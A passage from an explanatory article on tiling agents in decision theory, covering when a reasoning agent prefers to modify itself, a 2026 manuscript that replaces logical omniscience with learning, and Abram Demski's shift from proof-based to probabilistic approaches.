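By fairness, the modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the other response will be the one in that pair. By action coordination, that response also looks best by itself. The agent knows it will choose that response anyway, so the modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

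A memory experiment shows why the coordination assumption matters. An agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and otherwise nothing. Suppose its prior assigns an 80 percent probability that it chooses red on the other try. Red then has an expected payoff of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red. The agent would strictly prefer a modification that made it choose green both times, because it would then earn $10.

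Faith in joint argmax is also demanding, because the agent must either know the exact value of a choice it has not yet worked out or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also acknowledge that the proof requires an agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. The framework of Christiano and colleagues could handle these but is uncomputable.

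The theorem does not cover changes like axiom revision, which could affect a reasoner's responses to every later observation. It also does not rule out self-modification when the modification is as good as the best ordinary action. And it does not show that the agent's prior is good. A UDT agent whose prior treated ¬Con(PA) as certain would keep acting on that belief, and could still satisfy all five assumptions.

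Replacing the prior with a logical inductor would remove the need for omniscience, but an inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Choosing actions based on those prices could therefore lead to poor decisions.

### Learning in place of omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed online manuscript from 2026, summarizes the assumptions of the 2025 theorem as a coherent prior and logical omniscience, and tries to replace omniscience with learning. It first allows the assumption of faith in joint argmax to be wrong by up to ε. The original proof uses this assumption only once, so the agent then prefers a modification by at most ε. Mistakes about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure add similar amounts to this bound.

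The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns what each pair of responses is worth. The agent's preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches 0 if certain conditions hold. The result still requires fairness and limited self-modification. It also requires either a restriction on how the agent's responses to different observations are related, or a commitment to keep trying every pair of responses at a rate that falls towards 0. Fairness lets the agent try these pairs without modifying itself.

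A guarantee about the average is weak here. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a modification on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds, it has had this preference only 100 times, or 1 percent of the time, and the average keeps falling towards 0. Yet the bad rounds never stop, and on any of them the agent might make a change it can't undo. According to the manuscript, the exploration method also can't be used by an agent with only one decision to make.

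### Proofs or probabilities?

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he finds the probabilistic solutions less suspicious than the workarounds for Löb's theorem. He also thinks maximizing expected value describes agents better than acting only on proofs does. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He would also want to show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents.

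A defender of proofs can reply that small chances of error add up over many steps, while the conclusion of a proof is as certain as its axioms, however long the proof is. If each of 100 generations independently had a 99 percent chance of choosing a safe successor, the chance that all of them did so would be about 37 percent. Attempts to build tiling agents from logical inductors have run into a similar difficulty. In one preliminary result, the agent learns to trust its own future choices over certain fixed alternatives, but only for a constant number of steps. Extending the result would require more and more approximations to be accurate at once, and the newer ones may not have had time to become accurate.

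This is a good reason to want proofs where a single mistake would be irreversible. But a proof-based agent is safe only if its axioms are sound, and an unsound axiom can affect every generation at once.

Abram Demski now puts less emphasis on perfecting decision theory, according to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme. He is instead studying trust between two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. The existing self-trust theorems do not establish when one inductor should trust the other.
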